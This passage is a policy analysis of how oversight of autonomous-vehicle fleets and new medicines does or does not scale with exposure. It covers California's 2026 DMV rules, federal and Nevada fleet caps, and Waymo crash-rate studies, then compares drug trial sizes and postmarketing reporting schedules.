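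When harm comes from many cars stopping at once, the size of the fleet matters even if each car is very safe. Multiplying an event rate by exposure gives the expected number of stops in a year, but not how many will happen together. A blackout affects every car in the area at once, and all of them may need help from the same remote staff. Ten test cars in the same blackout would have been a nuisance. They might have revealed that the software handled dark traffic signals badly, but not that the company's phone line would fail when hundreds of cars stopped in one evening.

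### The 2026 rules

The DMV was already rewriting its rules by then. It had published a first draft in August 2024, and it announced the final version on April 28, 2026, in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The main change to the permit steps is that a company must now drive a minimum distance on public roads before it can apply for the next permit. The table gives the requirements for vehicles that need no human driver. The testing requirements come from the DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations*, and those for deployment, the final step, come from its *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*.

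| | Testing with a driver | Driverless testing | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it allows | Tests with a trained driver in the seat, no fares | Tests with nobody in the driver's seat, no fares | Paid rides or deliveries, sale or lease to the public |
| Miles needed first, ordinary vehicles | None on public roads | 50,000 with a driver | 50,000 without a driver |
| Miles needed first, heavy trucks | None on public roads | 500,000 with a driver | A further 500,000 without a driver |
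| How long it lasts | Two years, renewable | Two years, renewable | Until the DMV withdraws it or the company gives it up |

Low-speed vehicles need only 10,000 miles at each step. The old rules barred truck companies from using driverless vehicles on California's roads. Under the new rules, they can drive up to 400,000 of each 500,000 miles in other states if they supply the same data.

Driving 50,000 miles without a crash is weak evidence that a car is safe. At the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used, 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, a car as safe as an average human driver would have a 91% chance of doing so. A car that crashed five times as often would still have a 62% chance. A test driver is also present during the first 50,000 miles to prevent crashes, which makes a clean record even less informative. Over 500,000 miles, the chances fall to 39% for the safer car and about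 1% for the more dangerous one, so if trucks crashed at the same rate, the truck requirement would distinguish much better between good and bad systems. At its average pace since 2023, Waymo's fleet drives 50,000 miles in about 20 hours.

The company has to drive those miles and submit the results, but the miles don't have to be free of crashes. The DMV decides whether the vehicles pose an "unreasonable risk". The law firm Covington points out in *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) that this leaves the department a lot of discretion. For example, the DMV must approve a testing permit application that is "sufficient", but it decides which applications meet that standard.

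The permit decision therefore depends more on the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough for its intended use. Each permit application must describe a safety case that covers hazards from malfunctions, hazards that arise even when the system works as designed, risks specific to machine learning, cybersecurity, and day-to-day operation. The DMV may consult outside experts when it reviews the description.

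The DMV can now order restrictions like the one it had to negotiate with Cruise. It can reduce the number of cars in an area, shrink the area or the hours of operation, or require a test driver or support worker on board. For a deployed fleet, it normally has to give 30 days' written notice, but it can act immediately if it finds an imminent hazard. To have the restriction lifted, the company submits data on how it has dealt with the problem. A fleet reduction directly limits exposure, but the DMV can impose one only in response to a problem, not because the fleet has reached a certain size.

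Since July 1, 2026, police officers who see an autonomous car break a traffic law have also been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer. The company must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 hours if the officer marks it for priority review. A human driver who collects enough tickets loses their license, but these notices carry no set penalty, and the State Assembly found it unclear what the DMV would do with them. The DMV can respond to a notice by asking the company to identify every incident of the same type. One officer's observation can therefore lead to a count across the whole fleet, which makes sense because the cars share the same software.

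### Disengagement reports and their replacements

The 2026 rules abolished disengagement reports and introduced several new ones. The table compares what the DMV has required under each permit.

| Rules | Data | Testing with a driver | Driverless testing | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Crashes | Within 10 days | Within 10 days | Not required |
| 2018 | Disengagements | Yearly | Yearly | Not required |
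| 2026 | Crashes | Federal deadlines | Federal deadlines | Federal deadlines |
| 2026 | Miles driven | Monthly | Monthly | Quarterly |
| 2026 | System failures | Monthly | Not required | Quarterly, if the car needs a human ready to take over |
| 2026 | Immobilizations | Not required | Monthly | Quarterly, for driverless cars |
| 2026 | Hard braking | Monthly | Monthly | Not required |
| 2026 | Police notices | Within 24 or 72 hours | Within 24 or 72 hours | Within 24 or 72 hours |

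Companies file crash reports on the federal form. California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Second Modified Regulatory Text* explains that they must now keep reporting to the DMV on the same terms even if the federal government rescinds its order. It also explains that companies had 120 days to set up their reporting before the new test data were due. For deployed fleets, the first quarter covered was July to September 2026.

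The California DMV dropped disengagement reports. According to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because companies had to include precautionary and routine interventions. A company whose test drivers took over at the slightest doubt would look worse than one whose drivers waited. Industry commenters had asked for a narrower measure, partly to avoid the work of reporting events unrelated to safety. Companies now report only when a test driver took over because a malfunction or degradation kept the system from driving reliably.

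This is a good reason not to rank companies by their disengagements, but the replacement depends more on the company's judgment about why the driver took over. If a system that is working normally misreads an intersection and the driver grabs the wheel, it isn't clear that anything has malfunctioned, but a regulator would certainly want to know. Still, a company must report a system failure even if its simulations predict that no crash would have followed.

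The definition of an immobilization could also exclude many stops. It covers a driverless car that stops in an active traffic lane and can't continue, so somebody has to retrieve it or drive it away, in person or remotely. A car that blocks a lane for ten minutes and then drives on by itself does not seem to count. Since Waymo's cars eventually completed their trips after the blackout, many of the 1,593 stops might never have appeared in an immobilization report, even though they kept dispatchers on the phone. For stops that do count, the report must include how long the car was stuck, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle and whether other cars from the same fleet were stuck within 50 meters.

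Hard braking is the only new measure that companies stop reporting at deployment. During testing, a company must report each time a car brakes at more than 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 meters per second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more. The measure is sensible, since rear-end collisions made up 58% of the autonomous-vehicle crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022, and federal regulators investigated Cruise over hard braking in 2023. Near misses are also much more common than crashes, so they are especially useful when a fleet is small. A large fleet has enough crashes to estimate a crash rate directly, which may be a fair reason to stop collecting braking data. But braking data would probably reveal a bad software update sooner than crash data would, and a bad update to a deployed fleet affects far more people.

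### Objections to the rules

Industry's main complaint about the safety case was that it was too broad. Covington reports that commenters said California was asking for more than standard industry definitions do, including the one in UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products. The DMV rejected this objection. Some companies also worried about showing confidential material to outside experts, and the DMV replied that contracts would protect it.

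The DMV did make concessions on the wording of the safety case requirement. According to its statement of reasons, the final rules no longer require a "completed" safety case, because companies have to keep refining the document throughout the system's life. They also no longer require "compliance with" the listed areas, since no single safety standard covers automated driving. And a company only has to explain how its evidence supports its argument, without submitting all the evidence, which the DMV thought might be highly technical and voluminous. This makes the document easier to review. An outside expert who sees only a description of the evidence can still find gaps in the reasoning, but can't easily tell whether a test was well designed.

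Truck companies objected to a draft requirement to give the DMV a list of every route and local road on which they would operate. They said the list would be burdensome to maintain, "especially as operations scale". The DMV agreed and removed the requirement. It kept the restrictions on driverless trucks using roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, and said it would rely on safety cases, regular data and its power to request information about incidents. The duty to maintain the list would have grown with a company's operations, and the DMV dropped it partly for that reason, though the list may well have been a poor use of everyone's time.

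San Francisco's transport agency, the SFMTA, had the opposite concern about the rules for emergency calls. From July 2026, companies must answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, and the person who answers must understand the car's situation. Two-way voice links in the cars must meet the same standard. The agency was disappointed that a company could satisfy the DMV by certifying in its application that it would do this. It had suggested regular data on how quickly companies actually connect callers, but the adopted rules still rely on certification and do not require that data.

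### Does any duty grow with use?

The 2026 rules ended the sharpest division in the old stage-based system, under which the DMV's reporting requirements stopped at deployment. The department now receives crash reports and mileage for deployed cars, so it can calculate a crash rate from its own data and see whether the rate changes as a service expands. Mileage for commercial fleets is broken down by vehicle, so the DMV can also count the cars in use.

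No reporting duty in California becomes stricter as a company drives more miles. A company that drives 100 million miles a year files the same quarterly reports as one that drives 100,000, with more entries in them. Several duties become lighter when a company moves from testing to deployment. It reports miles and immobilizations quarterly instead of monthly, and it no longer reports hard braking. It must renew a test permit every two years and submit a safety case each time, but a deployment permit does not expire.

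The DMV's deployment rules require a company to get approval before it extends its service to another area, type of road or time of day, adds a vehicle model, or raises the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour. To get it, the company must submit an updated safety case and complete at least 25,000 further test miles, or 250,000 for heavy trucks. It needs no such approval to add more cars of an approved model in an approved area, so it could multiply its fleet by ten without submitting another safety case under its deployment permit.

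The rules take fleet size into account more during testing, when fleets are smaller, than during deployment. A company that wants to test without drivers must tell local authorities how many vehicles it will use, but the equivalent notice for deployment need not include a number. The company must also add each new test car to its driverless testing permit, although the California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* classes this as a "basic update" that needs no substantive review. Under the DMV's testing rules, a company pays $50 for each additional batch of up to ten test cars, while a deployment application costs $3,275 for a fleet of any size.

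Regulators could reasonably review new places more closely than new cars. A new city may contain situations that the software has never handled, so the old event rate may no longer apply. Another hundred cars on familiar streets will mostly repeat what the existing ones do, and a further 25,000 test miles would reveal little about them. The blackout is an exception, because its effects depended on how many cars needed help at once. A review triggered by fleet size would have to examine matters such as how many remote staff are on duty and whether the company has rehearsed a citywide failure, rather than driving.

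The 30-second rule comes closest to a duty that grows with use. A company with 2,000 cars on the road needs far more staff to meet it than a company with 20, especially when many cars stop together. The rule has no fleet-size threshold, so a company can't avoid it by staying just below one. But it works only if someone measures the response times, and a certificate signed when the fleet was small is poor evidence that the company still meets the rule with a fleet ten times the size.

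## Vehicle rules that follow fleet size and miles driven

Under a California deployment permit, a company can add as many cars of an approved model as it likes. Federal regulators and Nevada limit the size of some robotaxi fleets, but neither has publicly tied the limit to how safely the cars drive. Evidence on safety comes from crash reports and mileage, and Waymo is the only company that volunteers its driverless mileage.

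### The federal cap of 2,500 vehicles

New cars in the United States must meet federal safety standards, most of which assume a human driver. A manufacturer whose design can't meet them may ask the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) for a temporary exemption, which covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year.

Zoox, an Amazon subsidiary, builds a robotaxi with no steering wheel and two rows of seats that face each other. NHTSA had already allowed the company to demonstrate the vehicle on condition that it charged no fares. In July 2026 the agency approved commercial service with up to 2,500 vehicles in each of the next two years (NHTSA, *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*). The formal notice (NHTSA, 2026) waives parts of eight standards, including those on windshield wipers, rear visibility and brakes.

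Whether this cap applies depends on a vehicle's hardware, regardless of whether a person or software drives it. Waymo adapts conventional cars, which don't need an exemption, so no federal cap applies to its fleet, which has driven more than 270 million miles without a driver. Zoox had 105 vehicles in July. The cap is a sensible way to limit how many people ride in cars with unusual crash protection, but a poor way to limit exposure to automated driving.

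The conditions that NHTSA attached to the exemption are better suited to that. According to Carrier Management (2026), Zoox must report crashes and inappropriate stops, publish maps of where it operates and keep its remote operators in the United States. The agency can adjust the conditions as it sees how the vehicles behave, or withdraw the exemption. It will also issue "Operational Authorizations", which may expand as Zoox's technology matures. These authorizations will probably constrain Zoox before the cap does, since the company would need more than twenty times its current fleet to use up the first year's allowance.

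The group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety thought Zoox had not earned the approval. Its general counsel, Peter Kurdock, told the Associated Press that "there really was no data behind the promises" (ABC News, *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels*, 2026). NHTSA's main finding, that the vehicle is as safe as one that meets the waived standards, is mostly a judgment about equipment. The same month, Zoox had recalled its whole fleet because the software might not detect heavy smoke.

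The cap may not last. Amazon hopes eventually to build up to 10,000 robotaxis a year. A draft bill from the chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee would raise the limit to 90,000, according to AlgeriaTech's *A Decade of Failed Attempts Ends With H.R.7390*. But the table of contents in the committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7389* (2026), a broader vehicle bill, lists no section on exemptions. The SELF DRIVE Act would let manufacturers leave out manual controls and would override state laws on autonomous vehicles, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). A House panel advanced the act in February by 12 votes to 11 (Smart Cities Dive, 2026), but in June Holland & Knight (2026) still thought it unclear whether the committee would reach a consensus.

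Congress may not need to act, because NHTSA is rewriting the standards and expects that exemptions for individual vehicles "may no longer be necessary" once it finishes. The only federal limit on the number of robotaxis would then no longer matter because of changes to rules on equipment such as mirrors and wipers, regardless of what the crash data showed.

### Nevada's first-year caps

Nevada directly caps the size of robotaxi fleets. On August 20, 2026, the state's transportation authority approved three companies to carry paying passengers in driverless cars in Clark County, which includes Las Vegas. For the first 12 months after it receives its permit, Tesla may run up to 5,000 vehicles, while Waymo and Aviari may run up to 1,000 each.

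The Nevada Department of Business & Industry's *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (2026) does not explain the difference. The caps may reflect the fleet sizes the companies planned, but they don't follow the publicly available safety evidence. Waymo has by far the longest published record of driverless miles, yet its cap is a fifth of Tesla's.

The announcement also doesn't set out what a company must show to run a larger fleet in its second year. Companies must report crashes, keep maintenance records and give first responders a 24-hour contact, and they need approval to change their service area or operating conditions. But if the cap simply lapses after 12 months, a company that had run ten cars would be as free to expand as one that had run a thousand. A time limit is a weak substitute for a mileage requirement because the time can pass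 without the company or the regulator learning much.

Other caps have little to do with crashes. *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026) describes a bill in Washington, DC that would limit each operator to 200 vehicles. It would also set a deadline for wheelchair-accessible cars and give rideshare drivers the right to bargain collectively. A city may reasonably want to protect jobs or limit traffic, but it would need different evidence to decide when to raise such a cap.

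### Crash reports without miles

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. It also covers driver-assistance systems that need constant human supervision, but with a higher reporting threshold. The agency created the order mainly to find defects and enforce recalls, but the reports are the only national source of data on driverless crashes.

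Until 2025, even trivial incidents counted as crashes. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers, gives the example of a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. The June 2025 amendment set a threshold of $1,000 in property damage for minor crashes, close to the one many states use for human drivers, and gave companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. The threshold makes it easier to compare these cars with human drivers, but it also means that a company's crash count could have fallen in the second half of 2025 with no change in how its cars drove.

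The order still doesn't require companies to report how many miles they drive, or how many of those miles had a human at the wheel. Without those figures, their crash counts can't be used to rank them. IIHS judged that 159 of the public-road crashes from 2021 to 2024 were serious enough for an ordinary person to have reported them to the police. Waymo had 89 of them, Cruise 50 and Zoox 10. Zoox's rate would have been 5 per million miles if it had driven 2 million miles, which is worse than the human rate IIHS calculated, but 0.5 if it had driven 20 million, which is far better.

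The same problem affects reports on driver-assistance systems. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) attributes Tesla's large share of these reports to the size of its fleet and does not imply that its cars are more dangerous per mile. It makes the same point about Waymo and Cruise.

A mileage figure that doesn't cover the same area as the incidents can be almost as bad as no figure. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divides autonomous-vehicle incidents from several states by miles driven in California alone. The result, 1.67 incidents per million miles, is therefore too high by an unknown amount. The number of incidents rose very slightly over time while the rate fell, but neither trend was statistically significant.

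Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, reduced 3,773 federal crash reports to 2,450 distinct incidents and found that companies fill in the form differently. Waymo enters "None" as the driver of a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator. A researcher who counts only the entries marked "None" therefore gets 455 Waymo crashes and one from any other company. Tow counts are also a misleading measure of damage. In 791 crashes only the automated car needed a tow, compared with 159 in which the other party did, because companies tow any car that can't resume driving itself, however light the damage.

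Without mileage, regulators can still compare the mix of crash types for driverless cars with the mix for human drivers, as Jang does. Crashes in which one car turns across another's path made up less than half as large a share of driverless crashes as of human ones, and single-vehicle crashes also made up a much smaller share. This comparison can show what a system is relatively good or bad at, but a company with a reassuring mix could still have far too many crashes.

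### Waymo's crash rates

The largest study of driverless crash rates is Waymo's own. It covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The study takes Waymo's crashes from the federal reports and compares them with police-reported crashes of human-driven passenger vehicles in the same areas, leaving out freeways. It adjusts the human rate to reflect the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drive most. For injury crashes, it also raises the human rate to account for the roughly 32% that people don't report to the police.

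The expected and actual numbers below follow from Waymo's published percentages. The intervals are calculated from those numbers and are somewhat too narrow because they leave out uncertainty in the human rate.

| Crashes involving | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An airbag deployment | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
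| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

These differences are too large to be plausibly explained by luck. The more serious doubts are about whether the two groups are comparable. According to *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), studies that account for mileage are much better evidence than incident counts, but they are reliable only to the extent that the two groups drove on similar roads in similar conditions.

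In an outside check from IIHS, *Rise of the machines* (2026), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger read each crash description to decide which crashes a reasonable person would have reported. Waymo had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. The rates were 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). With 64 crashes, the 95% interval for the 68% reduction runs from roughly 60% to 76%, again treating the human rate as exact.

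IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's figure, although the two used different methods. Their results look further apart in San Francisco, where Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes and IIHS found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes of all kinds. The gap is probably due in part to IIHS counting minor crashes there, and may also arise because Waymo adjusts for where its cars drive. The IIHS study isn't fully independent, because it used Waymo's mileage data.

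Several criticisms apply to the injury figures:

- Many of the cars are empty. Jang found no passenger on board in 52% of driverless crashes, and an empty car has nobody inside to injure. Among fairly severe crashes, this accounted for about 42% of the gap between automated and human-driven cars in how often somebody was hurt.
- The adjustment for unreported human crashes is uncertain. Removing it completely would cut the reduction in injury crashes from 82% to about 74%, so the conclusion survives.
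- Waymo classifies a crash as serious only after obtaining the police report, and lists it as "unknown" until then. With only three confirmed cases, another three would double the total, though the reduction would still be about 90%.
- The cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, as analysts cited by Quartz (2026) noted. The results may not carry over to freeways or to new cities.

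Waymo's crash rate also depends on whether empty miles are counted. In California, its cars had passengers on board for only about half of their miles. If the same is true elsewhere, dividing all its injury crashes by passenger miles alone gives about 1.3 per million, which is still only a third of the human rate per mile driven but about twice the figure Waymo publishes. Vehicle miles are the right measure for a pedestrian's risk from each passing car, but passenger miles are better for judging how much harm a city accepts for each journey.

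Waymo's cars are newer than most, but this seems to explain little of the difference in injury claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an insurance study over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Injury claims were 92% lower for Waymo than for all human-driven cars, and 90% lower than for recent human-driven cars with modern driver assistance.

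Few other companies have driven enough miles yet to be studied this closely. Even for Waymo, the work will be hard to scale. Teoh and colleagues read every crash description, a method they call "unsustainable" as fleets grow. Jang instead used a language model, which classified crash types correctly 74% of the time. Its classifications also tended to follow the company's account. Of the 26 crashes in which contact data showed that the automated car hit the other vehicle, the model classified only seven that way.

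### Which outcomes have enough miles

Waymo has driven far enough to judge injuries and airbag deployments. It has also driven far enough to judge serious injuries across all its cities combined, but not in every city separately. In Atlanta, it reports a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes because it had none. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) covered slightly earlier data, when human drivers would have been expected to have 1.2 such crashes over the same distance. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have had a 30% chance of having none. By June, the expected number had reached about 1.9 and that chance had fallen to 15%, which is stronger evidence but still not much.

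Deaths are harder to assess. Waymo groups them with serious injuries and publishes no separate rate. The recent U.S. rate is about 1.1 to 1.4 road deaths per 100 million miles. At 1.2, about 3.3 people would die over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 16% chance of no more than one death over that distance, so even a record that good would not establish that Waymo is safer. Waymo is only now approaching the RAND study's threshold of 275 million miles for a fleet with no deaths. The national rate also includes rural roads and freeways, which are poor comparisons for city driving.

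The same arithmetic shows how much a regulator could learn under each fleet cap. The table assumes that every car drives 50,000 miles a year and crashes at the human rates above.

| Cap | Miles a year | Injury crashes | Serious-injury crashes | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 cars (Washington, DC bill) | 10 million | 38 | 2 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 cars (Waymo or Aviari in Nevada) | 50 million | 189 | 11 | 0.6 |
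| 2,500 cars (first year of a federal exemption) | 125 million | 471 | 26 | 1.5 |
| 5,000 cars (Tesla in Nevada) | 250 million | 943 | 53 | 3 |

A cap of 200 cars limits the possible harm, but after a year the regulator would still have almost no information about serious injuries. A cap of 1,000 would provide useful evidence within months, because a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would be expected to have three serious-injury crashes in its first 14 million miles. Raising the cap to 5,000 would add little to that evidence and expose five times as many people to the risk while the regulator waits. On this reasoning, 1,000 is a defensible starting point for an unproven company, and Nevada would need a good reason to begin with 5,000.

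### Supervision after approval in Britain and Texas

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must authorise a vehicle before it can legally drive itself. The Act also requires the government to monitor how authorised vehicles perform on the road and to publish a report on it each year. The monitoring duty has no mileage threshold and does not end when a service becomes established. A named company remains responsible for how each vehicle drives, and regulators can fine that company or suspend the authorisation.

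The Act's safety standard is also stricter than Waymo's benchmark. It requires cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, whereas the average in American crash data includes people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A car could be safer than the average driver and still fail the British test. Checking whether a car passes would be difficult, because nobody records how many miles careful drivers cover.

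Most of this system has not yet been applied to a large fleet. In June 2025 the government said it would implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027 and allow pilot passenger services sooner. Uber and the British company Wayve launched the country's first autonomous rides in London in September 2026, according to Autonomous Vehicle International (2026).

Texas moved in 2026 from very light regulation to a licensing system. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that the new rules require licences, emergency response plans and stronger oversight of fleets, after robotaxis blocked first responders. Licences and emergency plans are duties tied to the stage of development, but cars already in service caused the problem that prompted them. In July, NHTSA complained of the same problem nationally. Injury rates per mile don't measure it, because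 a robotaxi can delay an ambulance without touching another vehicle.

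## Medicines: approval first, surveillance afterwards

A drug company can't sell a new medicine until a regulator has judged, mainly from trials in patients, that its benefits outweigh its risks. This standard is much more demanding than the one California sets for robotaxis. In the United States the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes the decision, while in Europe the European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses most new drugs.

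Once a drug is on sale, the number of people taking it can rise from a couple of thousand to several million. Regulators keep monitoring it, but the company's routine reports become less frequent over time, however many people take the drug.

### How many patients take a drug before approval

A new drug usually goes through three phases of trials. In phase 1, researchers give it to perhaps 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers, to find a tolerable dose. Phase 2 tests it in up to a few hundred patients with the disease. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment, typically in several hundred to 3,000 patients, and provides most of the evidence for approval.

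European, Japanese and American regulators have agreed on how many patients these trials should include in total when people will take the drug for more than six months for a condition that isn't life-threatening. The agreement is set out in *Population Exposure* (1995), a guideline from ICH, the body that harmonises their drug standards.

| Patients | Time on the drug | What regulators hope to learn |
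|---|---|---|
| About 1,500 in total | Any, including short courses | How common the frequent early side effects are |
| 300 to 600 | Six months | Whether side effects grow or fade, and whether delayed ones affect 0.5% to 5% of patients |
| 100 | One year | That no serious side effect strikes more than about 3% of patients in a year |

The 3% in the last row comes from applying the rule of three to 100 patients with no serious event. ICH does not expect trials to characterise side effects that occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients.

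Companies often, but not always, exceed these numbers. The median number of patients studied before approval was 1,708 for 161 ordinary new medicines, but only 438 for 39 medicines for rare diseases. Among 84 medicines meant for long-term use, about one in five fell short of the guideline's recommendations for six months of treatment, and a similar share fell short of those for twelve months.

Some of the guideline's exceptions depend on who will take the drug. Regulators may want a larger trial if the benefit is small, or if only a fraction of the people treated will benefit, as with a preventive medicine for healthy people. They may accept a smaller trial if few people have the disease. But the number of trial patients required doesn't rise with expected sales, so a drug for 50 million people needs no more of them than an otherwise similar drug for 500,000.

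The 1995 guideline also explicitly accepted less testing before approval in exchange for monitoring afterwards. Japan accepted as few as 500 patients because it had its own requirement for surveillance after a drug went on sale. Similarly, Europe let companies submit the twelve-month data after approval, while the United States and Japan wanted it before.

### What trials of this size miss

Suppose a drug causes liver failure in 1 patient in 10,000. A trial program with 1,500 patients would have a 14% chance of including even one case, but a million users would suffer about 100. If the drug caused liver failure in 1 patient in 1,000, the chance of seeing a case in the trials would rise to 78%. A single case would still be weak evidence that the drug was responsible, since people who don't take it sometimes get liver failure too.

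Delayed effects are harder to catch because few patients stay on the drug for long. If a side effect appears only after nine months and affects 1% of patients, there is a 37% chance that none of the 100 people treated for a year will have it. A side effect that takes five years to develop won't show up at all.

Even fewer trial patients can reveal interactions between drugs. If 5% of the 1,500 patients also take a particular blood thinner, only 75 people could reveal a bad reaction between the two. A reaction that harms 1% of people who take both would have roughly even odds of appearing in the trials at all. Patients outside trials take thousands of combinations, and trials often exclude the people with several illnesses who take the most drugs.

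Trials can also miss a modest increase in common events such as heart attacks. There may be many cases in the trial, but researchers can't tell whether the drug has added to them. ICH advises running a trial large enough to detect a specified increase when there is reason to expect one, but this doesn't help if nobody yet suspects the drug.

### Reports become less frequent with time

The US rules, *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences* in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), require a company to send the FDA a safety report every quarter for three years after approval, then once a year. Under the default schedule in the European Union's *Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001), reports eventually become even less frequent.

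| | United States | European Union (default) |
|---|---|---|
| Clock starts | At approval | At first sale |
| Years 1 and 2 | Every three months | Every six months |
| Year 3 | Every three months | Yearly |
| Year 4 | Yearly | Yearly |
| Year 5 onwards | Yearly | Every three years |

Neither schedule depends on how many patients take the drug. A drug might have 20,000 users in its first year and 2 million in its fifth. In the United States, each first-year report would cover three months of use by 20,000 people, or 5,000 patient-years. The fifth-year report would cover 2 million patient-years, 400 times as much. Under the European default, the next report might cover 6 million patient-years.

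The American schedule starts at approval, so a company that takes two years to start selling a drug will use up two of its three years of quarterly reports while nobody is taking it. The European schedule avoids this by starting at first sale, and before then it requires a report every six months.

Regulators can depart from both schedules. The FDA can extend or restart quarterly reporting, for example after approving a major change to the drug's use. In Europe, a legally binding list sets the reporting frequency for each active substance and overrides the standard schedule (EMA, *Introductory cover note to the List of European Union reference dates*, 2019). Regulators base each frequency on what they know of the substance's risks, and usually revise the list every month.

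Under the same directive, makers of generic drugs in Europe usually don't have to send periodic reports unless a regulator asks for them. Once a drug has generic versions, these companies may supply most of its users. The original maker still reports, and it makes little sense for twenty companies to analyse the same molecule separately. But the duty to report can then stay with a company whose share of the drug's users has shrunk.

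Europe has just replaced this legislation. The new pharmaceutical package was published on December 3 (EMA, 2026) and enters into force on December 23 (RAPS's *EU’s new pharmaceutical legislation to enter into force this month*, 2026). Most of it will not apply until late 2028, according to *A new pharmaceutical framework for Europe* (2026) from DG SANTE, the European Commission's health department. The Commission's original proposal left safety reporting mostly unchanged, apart from some relief for generics and biosimilars, which are near-copies of biological drugs (Citeline's *EU Pharma Revision Proposes Changes To Drug Safety Reporting*).

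### The duty that never lapses

Drug companies' duty to report adverse events has no end date in either the United States or Europe. In the United States, a company must tell the FDA within 15 days about any serious and unexpected adverse event, anywhere in the world, then investigate it and send follow-up reports. The FDA can withdraw a drug's approval if the company fails to keep records or make reports.

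An event is "unexpected" if the drug's label doesn't list it, or lists only a milder or vaguer version. Once the company adds liver failure to the label, new cases go into the periodic report instead. So if a known side effect becomes more common, perhaps because doctors have started prescribing the drug to frailer people, the FDA may learn of it only from an annual report. Until 1997 companies had to send a special report when a known serious reaction became more frequent, but the FDA dropped that requirement because the reports had rarely helped it find problems.

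The European duty is broader. Companies must report every serious suspected reaction within 15 days, whether or not the label mentions it. They have 90 days to report non-serious reactions that occur in the EU.

Like other incident reports, these increase in number with use. Through them, regulators should learn of a striking new side effect within weeks, however long the drug has been on the market, so the declining frequency of periodic reports is much less worrying than it looks in the table. The periodic report adds analysis, because someone at the company has to review all the cases together and say whether the overall assessment of the drug has changed.

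There is a reasonable case for asking for that analysis less often as a drug ages. The FDA's *Drug and Biologics Safety Surveillance Best Practice Statement* notes that products that have been on the market longer are generally less likely to produce new safety findings. But the decline seems to start later than the US schedule implies. In a 2017 JAMA study, Downing and colleagues followed 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. They counted a safety event when a company withdrew the drug for safety reasons, or when the FDA added a boxed warning (its most prominent kind) or issued a public safety communication.

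By that definition, 71 of the drugs, or 32%, had at least one safety event. The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years, so more than half of these drugs had their first event after quarterly reporting would normally have ended. A three-year cutoff therefore looks early, although the study doesn't show that a nine-month delay in a report harmed anyone, and many of the events were warnings about manageable risks.

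Events were more common among drugs that had received accelerated approval, which the FDA can grant based on an early indicator such as tumour shrinkage, before anyone knows whether patients live longer. This is roughly what we would expect if less evidence before approval leaves more to discover afterwards.

### Reports without a denominator

Most reports of side effects are spontaneous, meaning that a doctor, patient or relative noticed something and chose to report it. The FDA received more than 530,000 in 2008, according to U.S. Pharmacist. Spontaneous reports are good at revealing rare and unusual reactions, which no trial is large enough to find, but very poor at showing how often a reaction occurs.

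Spontaneous reports, like robotaxi crash reports without mileage, don't show how many people were exposed, and they miss an unknown share of the events. Suppose the FDA receives 200 reports of a reaction to a drug. The true rate is 1 in 1,000 if doctors report one case in ten and 2 million people take the drug, but 1 in 50 if doctors report one case in a hundred and 1 million people take it.

The fraction of side effects that people report also changes. As the FDA notes, heavy media coverage of a safety issue stimulates reporting, so the number of reports can jump even though the drug is no more dangerous than before. The number can also fall as doctors get used to a side effect and no longer think it worth reporting.

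European periodic reports partly address the denominator problem. They must include sales volumes, any prescription data the company holds and an estimate of how many people took the drug. But packs sold are only a rough guide to patients treated, and knowing the denominator doesn't reveal the cases that nobody reported.

Doctors' reports can also miss a drug's side effect when it is a common illness. If a healthy young person's liver fails a week after they start a new pill, the doctor suspects the pill, but a heart attack in a 70-year-old with arthritis gives the doctor no particular reason to suspect a drug. Even if a drug raises the number of heart attacks by half, each extra case looks like an ordinary one, so doctors may report hardly any of them.

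### Rofecoxib

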